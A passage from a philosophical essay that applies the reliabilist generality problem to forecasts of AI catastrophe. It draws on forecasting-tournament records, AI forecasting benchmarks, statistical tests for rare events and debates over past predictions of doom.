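All these attempts to choose a type assume that at least one type would give the right verdict. Baker-Hytch denies this for beliefs that people reach by complex inference to the best explanation, such as the historian Richard's belief that King Alberich freed the slaves. He claims that every description of such reasoning is too broad or too narrow. If he is right, the generality problem has no solution for these beliefs, no matter who chooses the type or why.

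Rao's forecast has the features that cause the problem. Small changes in events would have given Rao different evidence. For example, if the colleagues who raised deliberate misuse had missed the discussion, Rao might have stayed at 5%. The details also affect how good the forecast is, because raising an estimate in response to a strong objection is better than raising it in response to a weak one.

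Rao is worse off than Richard in one way. If Alberich freed the slaves, that event left coins and chronicles for Richard to find, but a future catastrophe has left no traces for Rao to examine.

A reliabilist could apply the theory only to simple beliefs, such as the belief someone forms about the time by looking at a clock. Baker-Hytch considers this option, but he thinks that most scientific, philosophical and historical beliefs are complex. Reliabilists who restricted the theory in this way could not use it to judge most of the forecasts that people argue over.

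A better answer is to assess the parts of the reasoning separately. Richard trusts one of his chroniclers because historians have checked that writer's other claims and found them very accurate. "Believing what this chronicler reports" is a type with many instances and a success rate that people can estimate. So some of the strength of Richard's evidence comes from simpler, tested processes. A reliabilist could grade those processes first and then ask whether Richard's way of combining their results is conditionally reliable. The reliabilist would still have to choose a type for this last step, but that type would no longer have to account for everything that makes Richard's evidence good.

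This approach helps less with Rao. An assessor could check the records of past disasters and the multiplication, but would have no comparable way to test the 0.25 probability that Rao gave to people failing to notice or correct the problem in time. The result depends heavily on that figure. The product of the four steps would be 1% if it were 0.05 and 10% if it were 0.5. An evidentialist who asked what supported the 0.25 would have just as much trouble grading it.

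## What forecasting records show about methods and how far skill carries over

Rao's 0.25 has no track record, but psychologists have collected records for other kinds of forecast since the 1980s. A reliabilist can use these records to see which differences between forecasts go with differences in accuracy. If two descriptions of the same reasoning place it in groups with similar scores, it hardly matters which description an assessor picks, but on questions about AI the scores have sometimes differed a great deal.

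### Habits that go with accuracy

In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) traces this research to the 1980s, when Tetlock was puzzled that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Tetlock began asking experts for probabilities, and over about two decades he scored the forecasts of 284 of them. As a group they did worse than simple rules such as extending the current trend. Their style of thinking helped to explain why some did better than others. Those who drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions beat those who explained everything with one big theory. An assessor might therefore be able to recognise good reasoning before the outcomes were known.

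The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers and others, tested this idea on a much larger scale. It competed in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for geopolitical and economic events, most of which resolved within about a year. Each year the project named the most accurate 2% of volunteers superforecasters and put them in teams of their own.

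In a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. The more accurate participants tended to have higher cognitive ability, more political knowledge and more open minds. They also spent longer on their forecasts and updated them more often. Training in probability and working in a team also improved accuracy.

Most of these findings are correlations, but the project assigned people to training and teams at random, so it could measure the effects of both. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that training of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in each of the four years. If untrained forecasters scored 0.20, trained ones would have scored between 0.178 and 0.188. The training taught people to look for reference classes, adjust their forecasts as news came in, consider other perspectives and review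 their mistakes. Everyone who took the training got all of this advice together, so the experiment couldn't measure how much each piece contributed.

Pavel Atanasov and colleagues studied updating in a 2020 analysis of over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from the same tournament. The best forecasters made frequent, small changes, while weaker ones tended to restate their first estimate or make rare, large changes.

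Frequent updaters scored better partly because the tournament averaged a forecaster's scores over the days a question was open. Suppose two people give 60% to an event that eventually happens, and the question stays open for 100 days. After strong news in its favour on day 50, one of them moves to 95%. The person who stays at 60% scores 0.16 every day. The other scores 0.16 for 50 days and 0.0025 for the rest, which averages about 0.08, though their original forecasts were equally good. An official who has to act on Rao's 8% today can't benefit from revisions Rao may make in 2060.

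Atanasov and colleagues found that forecasters who updated in small steps were more accurate because their initial estimates were better. Rao's one revision, from 5% to 8%, is hard to classify as small or large, because it is a change of only three percentage points but raises the estimate by 60%.

In a 2022 paper, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues used computer text analysis to look for signs of skill in forecasters' written rationales. They compared people ranging from casual online workers to superforecasters, across several tournaments. The top forecasters mentioned more comparison classes and showed more *dialectical complexity*, meaning they acknowledged conflicting considerations and tried to reconcile them. Training and teamwork, which made forecasts more accurate, also made rationales more like those of superforecasters.

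This is the best evidence that a reader can recognise a good forecasting process, and a reason to count some of the 60 patterns in the rationale-scoring scheme described earlier as merits. The connection may weaken once forecasters know what readers are looking for, since anyone can add a paragraph beginning "on the other hand". It also links groups of rationales to average scores, so a well-written rationale can still accompany a bad forecast.

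Rao would do well on these tests because Rao's rationale includes a comparison class, a set of opposing arguments and a change made in response to them. But the research links those features to accuracy on short-range geopolitical questions. On such questions, about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next. This is evidence that their success wasn't just luck, but it doesn't show how well they would forecast on a different subject or over a much longer period.

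### Forecasts over 25 years

In 2023, Tetlock, Karvetski and two colleagues published a rare test of longer-range forecasts. Tetlock had asked specialists and generalists in 1988 and 1997 how likely countries were to acquire nuclear weapons, or national borders were to change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these periods ended in 2022.

Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster over longer time horizons on borders, where specialists had no advantage at short range. An assessor who put all these judgements into one type, "long-range forecasts by specialists", would miss the difference between the two topics.

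The researchers also worked out how the scores would have changed if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have been bigger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, while a nuclear war before then would have eliminated it. This calculation applies Dunn's advice to look at nearby worlds as well as actual results, and it shows that even a 25-year record can depend heavily on one event.

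Tetlock and colleagues chose these topics to give forecasters a fair chance. Borders and the list of nuclear powers change slowly, so a forecaster who expects little change will usually be right. Rao's forecast covers a period roughly three times as long and concerns a technology that has been changing quickly.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, is the tournament closest to Rao's question. It included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some of them specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biological threats and others in existential risk generally. Participants first forecast alone, then exchanged arguments in teams, revising their forecasts and rationales as they went.

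The organisers couldn't pay people for correctly predicting extinction. *The Extinction Tournament* explains that they offered most of the money for other things, such as persuading fellow participants, forecasting intermediate events like a small pandemic, and guessing other participants' answers.

In *reciprocal scoring*, people earn money by guessing each other's answers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that ordinary tournaments suit existential risk badly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly. Reciprocal scoring gives faster feedback. The idea is that if careful people tend to get closer to the truth, the best way to predict their answers is to work out the truth yourself.

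In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that scoring forecasters on how well they predict others' forecasts has worked in some settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. They doubt that it works for AI extinction, where more effort may not bring forecasters closer to the truth and they can easily copy the published medians of earlier forecasts. A good score would then show only that a forecaster knows what others think. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, this is weak evidence that the lower probabilities are more accurate.

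The table shows the median estimates for 2100. "Catastrophe" again means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts in the last two rows are the AI specialists.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

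The two groups disagreed most about AI, and estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. Rao's 8% estimate for a catastrophe lies between the two medians in the third row, although Rao also counts permanent loss of control, which the tournament's definition excludes.

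Months of discussion changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayesians should. They suggest it would make more sense if people look for evidence that confirms their views once they no longer expect to be embarrassed by the results. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future.

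If that explanation is right, applying a short-range record to a long-range forecast is harder still. People may reason differently when nobody can check their answer for decades, so the same person's record and forecast could come from different processes.

The groups also differed in ways unrelated to forecasting skill or knowledge of AI. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement worry about existential risk. Just over half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader of the results suggested that the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange possibilities. The expert medians therefore reflect the views of the people who took part better than those of experts in general.

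In a separate survey, the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they asked for percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, expected the format to affect the experts and superforecasters less because they had thought about the subject before or had more practice with probabilities. Still, forecasting in odds and forecasting in percentages may be different types of process, though few people would mention the format when describing how they reached a forecast.

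### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares with the forecasts. AI had progressed faster than either group expected. The next table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

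| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better in every row, but their forecasts were still poor. On the Olympiad question, the experts' forecast of 8.6% has a Brier score of about 0.84, and the superforecasters' 2.3% has a score of about 0.95. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored.

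On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

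Superforecasters predicted less technological change than experts did in both fields, which made them more accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture and less accurate about AI. Expecting new technology to arrive slowly could be one psychological habit with a good record on one subject and a bad record on the other. An assessor who used Lyons's rule and classified forecasts only by the mental process behind them would have to average the two records.

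Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But the typical participant did not beat simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules do well on both.

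Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over relying on individuals. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extension. For a reliabilist, "taking the median of a group's forecasts" is therefore a better type than "making a forecast alone", at least on questions like these. Rao listened to other forecasters but did not average their figures, so Rao's 8% does not clearly belong to either type.

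The institute also checked whether people who were more accurate in the short run tended to give higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlation between accuracy and the estimate of each risk was close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This could mean that short-range skill doesn't carry over to existential risk, but the test was too weak to establish that. With only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on who looks accurate. The people most and least worried about AI had also given similar answers to 45 shorter-run questions, so events in 2025 could do little to show which group is right about 2100. An assessor therefore can't use these scores to choose between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%.

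### Forecasts of AI progress since 2025

Four AI results are a small sample, and they are closely related because the same general improvement in language models contributed to all of them. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and took part in an AI forecasting panel, scores a later and broader set of forecasts, covering 18 months, and finds the same ranking. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better but still expected it to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and things they said would happen in six months generally took between six and 18 months.

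Some of the misses were large. Most forecasters on the panel expected that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person three hours, with an 80% success rate. AI systems reached that level in April. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

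Experts made one of the biggest mistakes. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median prediction was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and Todd writes that it seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

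Todd explains two of his errors in enough detail to show what was wrong with the method. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration in AI progress would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. He treated a rise from 2% to 4% like a rise from 10% to 12%, but when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is more like one from 10% to 20%. This may be partly why he expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

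Compromising between two trends would be sensible in many fields, and forecasters learn this sort of caution from geopolitics, where dramatic changes often don't last. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

His comparison is limited because he chose which forecasts to include, some of them his own, and he mostly checks whether a central estimate was too high or too low instead of calculating scores. It also covers a single period in which AI advanced quickly, so anyone inclined to expect fast progress would look good. The company leaders may have done well for that reason. If progress had stalled in 2025, the ranking might have been reversed, just as a single war would have changed the ranking of Tetlock's specialists.

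The accuracy of the forecasts also differed by subject. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Todd may have been too optimistic about the revenue of AI companies, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026. "Forecasting AI" thus includes predicting both what AI systems can do and how the rest of the world will respond, and people have been much worse at predicting what the systems can do.

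### AI systems as forecasters

An assessor can never be sure that Rao reasons the same way on two occasions. An AI forecasting system comes closer to using the same process each time, because its developers can fix the model, the instructions and the search tools and run the whole procedure on thousands of questions. This gives a reliabilist a detailed description of a process with many instances, which the psychological approach could not supply for Rao.

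One such system, made by the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for information, and discards anything irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability. Rao did something similar, with colleagues instead of other models.

These systems have improved quickly. The main comparison with superforecasters comes from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. In an earlier round, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, found that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically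 indistinguishable from superforecasters. For Cassi's system the *p*-value was 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as favourable to the superforecasters as the one observed would arise about 41% of the time.

Results from the forecasting platform Metaculus support the same conclusion. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The bots were 20 points per question behind in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 behind in spring 2026 and only 0.26 behind that summer, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A team of all 274 bots was about 12 points behind. Adding more forecasters had helped in the 2022 tournament, but here it brought in many weak ones, so "AI forecasting bot" is clearly too broad a type to be of much use.

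Some researchers think such comparisons overstate the AI systems' skill. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that when a system answers questions about the past, its search results may reveal what happened. Live tests such as ForecastBench avoid this problem, but Good Judgment argues in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters in the comparison weren't working as they normally do. They answered their questions in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, although discussion and updating are central to their usual method. Good Judgment also objects to questions such as whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, which have little in common with the problems governments bring to forecasters. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result.

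The company's most interesting objection is that the AI systems may be copying market prices rather than making their own forecasts. Half of the questions on ForecastBench come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and participants saw the market's current probability before they answered. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. A system that copies a good price will score well, but its reliability depends on other people's forecasting.

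Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, investigates this with 423,396 resolved forecasts. ForecastBench converts an adjusted Brier score *B* into an index on which higher is better:

index = (1 − √*B*) × 100

A forecaster who always says 50% gets a *B* of 0.25 and an index of 50. Dominus calculates the score a forecaster would get by repeating the market price and compares it with other scores on market questions.

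| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the market price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price they saw | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of the 527 forecasters with enough answers to test, 442 did significantly worse than the price. After a correction for running so many tests, none did significantly better. Superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest. Dominus argues that these two can fairly be tested without the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. Without the correction, both beat the price.

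The first two rows of the table illustrate the generality problem. The same models answered the same questions, and the rows differ only in whether the models saw a market price. Without it, they did barely better than answering 50% every time. An assessor who described both processes as "a language model forecasting an event" would group a nearly worthless process with a fairly good one. There is no well-informed market price for the models to copy when forecasting an AI catastrophe by 2100, so their record without prices would be more relevant.

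That doesn't show that the best systems depend on prices, because, as Dominus warns, we can't tell how a system arrived at a forecast from the forecast's resemblance to the price. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who has worked with an AI forecasting company, attributes their success instead to how quickly they do research. A system can do a week's research in half an hour, so it can support almost every part of a forecast with historical base rates where a person would have to rely on judgement. For one question, the company's system read election results in Amharic on the Ethiopian election board's website. He thinks this advantage outweighs the systems' weaknesses, which include overconfidence and missed connections.

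If he is right, AI systems succeed largely by doing more of what Karvetski and colleagues found in superforecasters' rationales, and their advantage should shrink when there are few useful base rates. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that researchers need to find out how their performance declines on other kinds. One of his examples is the conditional question, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Each of Rao's steps after the first is a conditional question. An AI system could estimate a probability for each of the four steps and multiply them, but even an excellent record on elections and football would not show how well it answers conditional questions.

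### Superforecasters and superforecasters on AI

"Superforecaster" began as a name for people with excellent scores on short-range geopolitical questions. Newspapers and governments now often treat it as a general qualification, so a superforecaster's estimate of AI risk seems to come from a highly reliable source. But at least some of these estimates also belong to a narrower type, "superforecasters predicting AI progress", and the records show that forecasts of this type have repeatedly been wrong in the same direction.

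Superforecasters seem to be less accurate on questions about AI progress, so among the rules for choosing types, statistical relevance gives the clearest reason to prefer the narrower type. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster with an outstanding record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe the forecast, because skill at predicting elections gives no reason to expect skill at predicting alien landings.

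Their example is more extreme than the case of AI. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on how governments, companies and armies behave, and superforecasters have a good record on questions about that behavior. So neither "AI" nor "geopolitics" describes the whole forecast.

We can avoid some of the difficulty by applying the records to individual steps. Rao's first step, that developers will build AI systems better than people at most strategically important work, is a question about AI progress. Suppose a superforecaster accepts Rao's other three figures but gives this step 0.2 instead of 0.8, which lowers the product from 5% to 1.25%. The record of underestimating AI progress is a good reason to distrust the 0.2, and so the lower total. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament more than quadrupled their estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction when asked to assume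 that AI as capable as people would arrive by 2070.

Suppose another superforecaster agrees that such systems are likely and gives the first step 0.8, but thinks people would almost certainly notice and correct a problem in time. This forecaster puts the third step at 0.05 instead of 0.25 and reaches a total of 1%. The errors about benchmarks, Olympiad medals and revenue give no reason to think that the second forecaster is wrong, even though both are superforecasters who gave almost the same low estimate of AI catastrophe.

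## What a track record can show about rare and unprecedented events

Forecasts of AI benchmarks and revenue have little bearing on whether people would notice and correct a dangerous AI system in time. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that no track record can show who is good at estimating the risk of extinction from AI. The questions forecasters have answered so far are too different from the question of extinction. Extinction would also be a rare event, and the usual scores hardly penalize overestimating rare events. Long-range forecasts also take decades to resolve.

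Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that a unique event can have a probability. They object to basing policy on a probability that nobody can justify. A government that stops companies from releasing open AI models, for example, owes those companies an explanation. A forecaster who can't explain a probability can offer only a good track record, so it matters whether such a record is possible.

### Two forecasters who differ only on rare events

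Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the problem of rare events with two imaginary forecasters, F and G. The true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that it reports 1% whenever the true probability is below 1%. F is the better forecaster, but how many forecasts would it take for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better average score?

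Their answer is around a trillion with the Brier score and around a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened.

We can check the Brier figure in three steps:

1. F and G differ only when the true probability *p* is below 0.01, and G's expected score is then worse by (0.01 − *p*)². Averaged over all events, the gap is 0.01³/3, or about 0.00000033.
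2. Individual scores vary far more than this because of luck. A perfect forecaster's Brier score has a standard deviation of about 0.2. If F and G each answer *N* different questions, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of about 0.28/√*N*.
3. For F to win 95% of the time, the expected gap must be 1.645 times that standard deviation. This gives *N* = (1.645 × 0.28 / 0.00000033)², or about 2 trillion.

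The same method gives about 2 billion for the logarithmic score. Narayanan and Kapoor got lower figures because they left out constant factors, but their conclusion still holds when those factors are included.

This conclusion depends on F and G forecasting *different* events, where one of them may get luckier questions. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out. When an event has a true probability of 60%, both say 60% and get the same score whatever happens. The table shows roughly how many questions each forecaster would then have to answer.

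| Questions | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for F and G, with probabilities from 0 to 1 | 2 trillion | 2 billion |
| The same for both, with probabilities from 0 to 1 | 81,000 | 108,000 |
| The same for both, with all probabilities below 1% | 810 | 1,080 |

The last row needs a hundredth as many questions as the row above because F and G disagree on every question. Its figures are the roughest because only about five of the events would happen, and each would greatly affect the scores. A thousand questions is still a lot, but a tournament could ask that many.

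### Three hundred events that don't happen

An assessor can test whether someone exaggerates rare risks without a rival forecaster, by collecting the events to which the person gave 1% and counting how many happened. If 1% was right every time and the events were independent, the chance that none of 300 would happen is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If none did happen, the assessor could therefore reject the 1% by the usual statistical standard. Larger estimates take fewer events to test. If Rao had given 8% to each of 36 independent events and none had happened, the assessor could reject the 8%, because 0.92³⁶ is also about 5%.

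G would usually pass this test. The events G overestimates have an average probability of 0.5%, so at least one of 300 such events would happen 78% of the time. But Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly worried about people who say 1% when the truth is more like one in a million, and those people would almost certainly fail. Their conclusion that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare risks is therefore too strong.

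The test is much less useful for showing that a very low estimate is right. The chance of seeing none of 300 events is 97% if each has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and almost 100% if each has a probability of 1 in a million. Ruling out every probability above 1 in a million would take about 3 million non-events.

The main obstacle is finding 300 questions that resemble the one about AI. "Events to which Rao gave 1%" could include sporting upsets and freak weather, and good forecasts of those would be weak evidence that Rao can forecast extinction. "Disasters caused by new technology" is closer, but an assessor would struggle to find 300 examples, and "extinctions caused by AI" has no resolved cases. This is the generality problem again, because someone has to decide which questions are similar enough to count.

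The questions must also be independent. An assessor could ask whether each of 300 companies will lose control of an AI system this year. But if the companies all train their systems in similar ways, they may all be safe or all be in danger for the same reason, so 300 results with no loss of control would provide much less evidence than 300 independent tests.

Scientists have solved this problem for asteroids. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to threaten humanity, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from the relationship between size and frequency. Scientists have a reason to put large and small impacts in one class because the same physics applies to both. The risk from AI depends on technological progress and governance, and nobody has a comparable model for extrapolating from minor AI accidents to extinction.

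### Who looks good before a disaster

Forecasters could share a bias for decades if there are no results to correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a few elections would expose a bias towards incumbents among election forecasters. They suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting.

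They also think the logarithmic score encourages high estimates. Someone who gives 0% to an event that happens gets an infinitely bad score, so they argue that an uncertain forecaster should choose a figure from the upper end of the plausible range. But the forecaster expects the best score from the average of the range, weighted by how plausible each figure is. If a forecaster thinks the probability of a disaster is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%, the best answer is about 1%. That is the credence this forecaster ought to have, though it may look inflated to someone who expected a figure midway between the two in orders of magnitude.

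Over short periods, scores can reward forecasters who underestimate rare risks. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, and one forecaster says 2% every year while another says 0%. The 0% forecaster has the better (lower) Brier score until the disaster happens, and there is a 55% chance that it won't happen in the first 30 years. When it does happen, the 0% forecast scores 1 and the 2% forecast scores 0.96. That 0.04 difference equals the lead the 0% forecaster builds up over 99 years without a disaster. A government that chose its advisers by their scores after 30 years would probably choose the one who had ruled the disaster out.

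### The argument that doom never comes

A popular argument against worrying about AI is that people have been predicting the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong, so people who predict an AI catastrophe are probably wrong too. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a careful version of this argument in *Enlightenment now* (2018). He cites the political scientist John Mueller's collection of more than seventy false predictions, whose deadlines were spread over several decades. He concedes that a non-event can't refute a probability, but he thinks that so many failures suggest a bias towards frightening people. In a newspaper essay adapted from the book, he compares the fear that AI will annihilate us to the panic about the Y2K bug, a fault in how computers stored dates that many people expected to cause chaos on 1 January 2000.

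The popular version classifies forecasts by their conclusion. A preacher who calculates the date of the Last Judgement from scripture and an astronomer who finds an asteroid on a collision course are both predicting doom, but nobody would trust them equally. This is Feldman's No-Distinction Problem again, since the type includes both good and bad reasoning. Rao's 8% may not belong to this type, because it implies that a catastrophe is unlikely.

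People who take warnings about AI seriously can also argue from past cases. Those who dismissed warnings about tobacco and leaded petrol were wrong, so perhaps those who dismiss warnings about AI are wrong too. Neither these cases nor cases of failed warnings help unless we know how often warnings of that kind come true.

We can never learn whether a process forecasts human extinction reliably by counting its successes, because nobody would be alive to record one. Anyone who checks the record will find that every extinction forecast whose deadline has passed was false, whether the risk was high or low and however well the forecasters reasoned.

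### Whether our survival is evidence

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who rely on the historical record will systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that could have prevented their existence. In one of their examples, each period has a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. A period therefore has a 50% chance of being quiet and a 5% chance of containing an eruption that people survive. Survivors would find eruptions in about 5/55, or one in eleven, of the periods in their record, so the true probability is 5.5 times as high as the record suggests.

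Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out important evidence, namely that anyone has survived at all. If eruptions were so common and so deadly, the chance of surviving even 20 periods would be 0.55²⁰, or about six in a million. Long survival is therefore strong evidence that such eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so over a long history the observed frequency is a good guide to the true probability.

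Thomas supports this with an imaginary Martian called Jill, who would exist whatever happened on Earth. Jill could look at Earth's long history and reasonably infer that deadly eruptions are rare. A person on Earth who knows the same facts has the same evidence and should draw the same conclusion, even though that person could never have observed a deadly eruption in the past. Some philosophers would dispute this because they disagree about what people can infer from their own existence, but the comparison with Jill is persuasive.

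If Thomas is right, people who cite failed predictions of doom have a point. Suppose that 20 forecasts each gave an 8% chance of extinction from a different cause by a date that has now passed. If all the forecasts were right and the causes were independent, humanity had only a 19% chance of surviving. If the true risk was 0.1% each time, it had a 98% chance. Our survival is therefore about five times as likely under the lower figure. This is evidence about those 20 dangers, but humanity has lived with advanced AI for only a few years, so its earlier survival is weak evidence about the risk from AI.

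### Predictions of lesser disasters

Most predicted disasters would have left someone to record them, so the track record of such predictions can include successes. Intelligent people have made some very confident mistakes about nuclear weapons. According to the Cato Institute, C. P. Snow, a novelist and scientist, was certain in 1960 that at least a few nuclear bombs would go off by 1970. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell expected that, unless something unforeseeable happened, by the end of the century human life would have ended, civilisation would have collapsed or a single government would rule the world. *Blip or Step Function?* reports that almost all experts in the 1950s and 1960s expected dozens of countries to acquire nuclear weapons.

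These forecasts failed clearly because they left so little room for error. It is harder to learn from a 2005 survey of national security experts described by Shermer (2016). On average, they gave a 29.2% chance of a nuclear attack by terrorists by 2015, and there was no attack. Shermer criticises the writer Phil Torres for attributing this to luck, and suggests other explanations, such as the difficulty of building a bomb. But the experts' own figure implied a 71% chance of no attack, so the result needs no special explanation. That result would have been only about 1.4 times as probable if the true risk had been 2%.

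Seventy failures would be much stronger evidence. If seventy people had each correctly given a different, independent disaster a 10% chance, the chance that none would happen would be less than one in a thousand. But Mueller was collecting only *false* predictions, so the length of his list doesn't show how often predictions of this kind fail. People's memories distort the record in the other direction. Gardner observes in *America's Decade of Terrorism?* that people forget warnings that come to nothing but hail someone as a visionary when a predicted disaster happens. To get a fair success rate, someone would have to record all the warnings of a certain kind in advance, as forecasting tournaments do.

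A warning can also fail to come true because people acted on it. Organisations around the world spent about $100 billion preparing for Y2K, and some programmers took credit when nothing serious happened. Pinker answers that many countries and small businesses did nothing to prepare and had no trouble either. This is a good reply because it compares those who prepared with those who didn't. Nobody could make that comparison for a catastrophe that would affect everyone at once.

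Pinker considers climate change and nuclear war real threats, and he says the Y2K panic does not show that all warnings are false alarms. He puts AI in a different category because of arguments about AI itself. One is that people clever enough to build an all-powerful system would not give it control of the world without testing it. An assessor can examine those arguments directly, and the record of end-times preachers has no bearing on whether they are sound.

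One person's forecasts are a narrower type than "predictions of doom". Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, examines the record of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk who has put the chance that misaligned AI will kill everyone at almost 100%. Yudkowsky had earlier predicted that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction, and that his own team could develop human-level AI before 2010. These forecasts share an author, a subject and a level of confidence with the current one, so they are a fair reason to be wary of deferring to his number. Garfinkel describes the examples as cherry-picked, so they don't give a success rate. They are also better evidence about Yudkowsky's sense of timing than about his view that a sufficiently powerful AI would be dangerous. Most forecasters have recently made the opposite mistake about timing, expecting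 AI to progress more slowly than it did.

### Probabilities without frequencies

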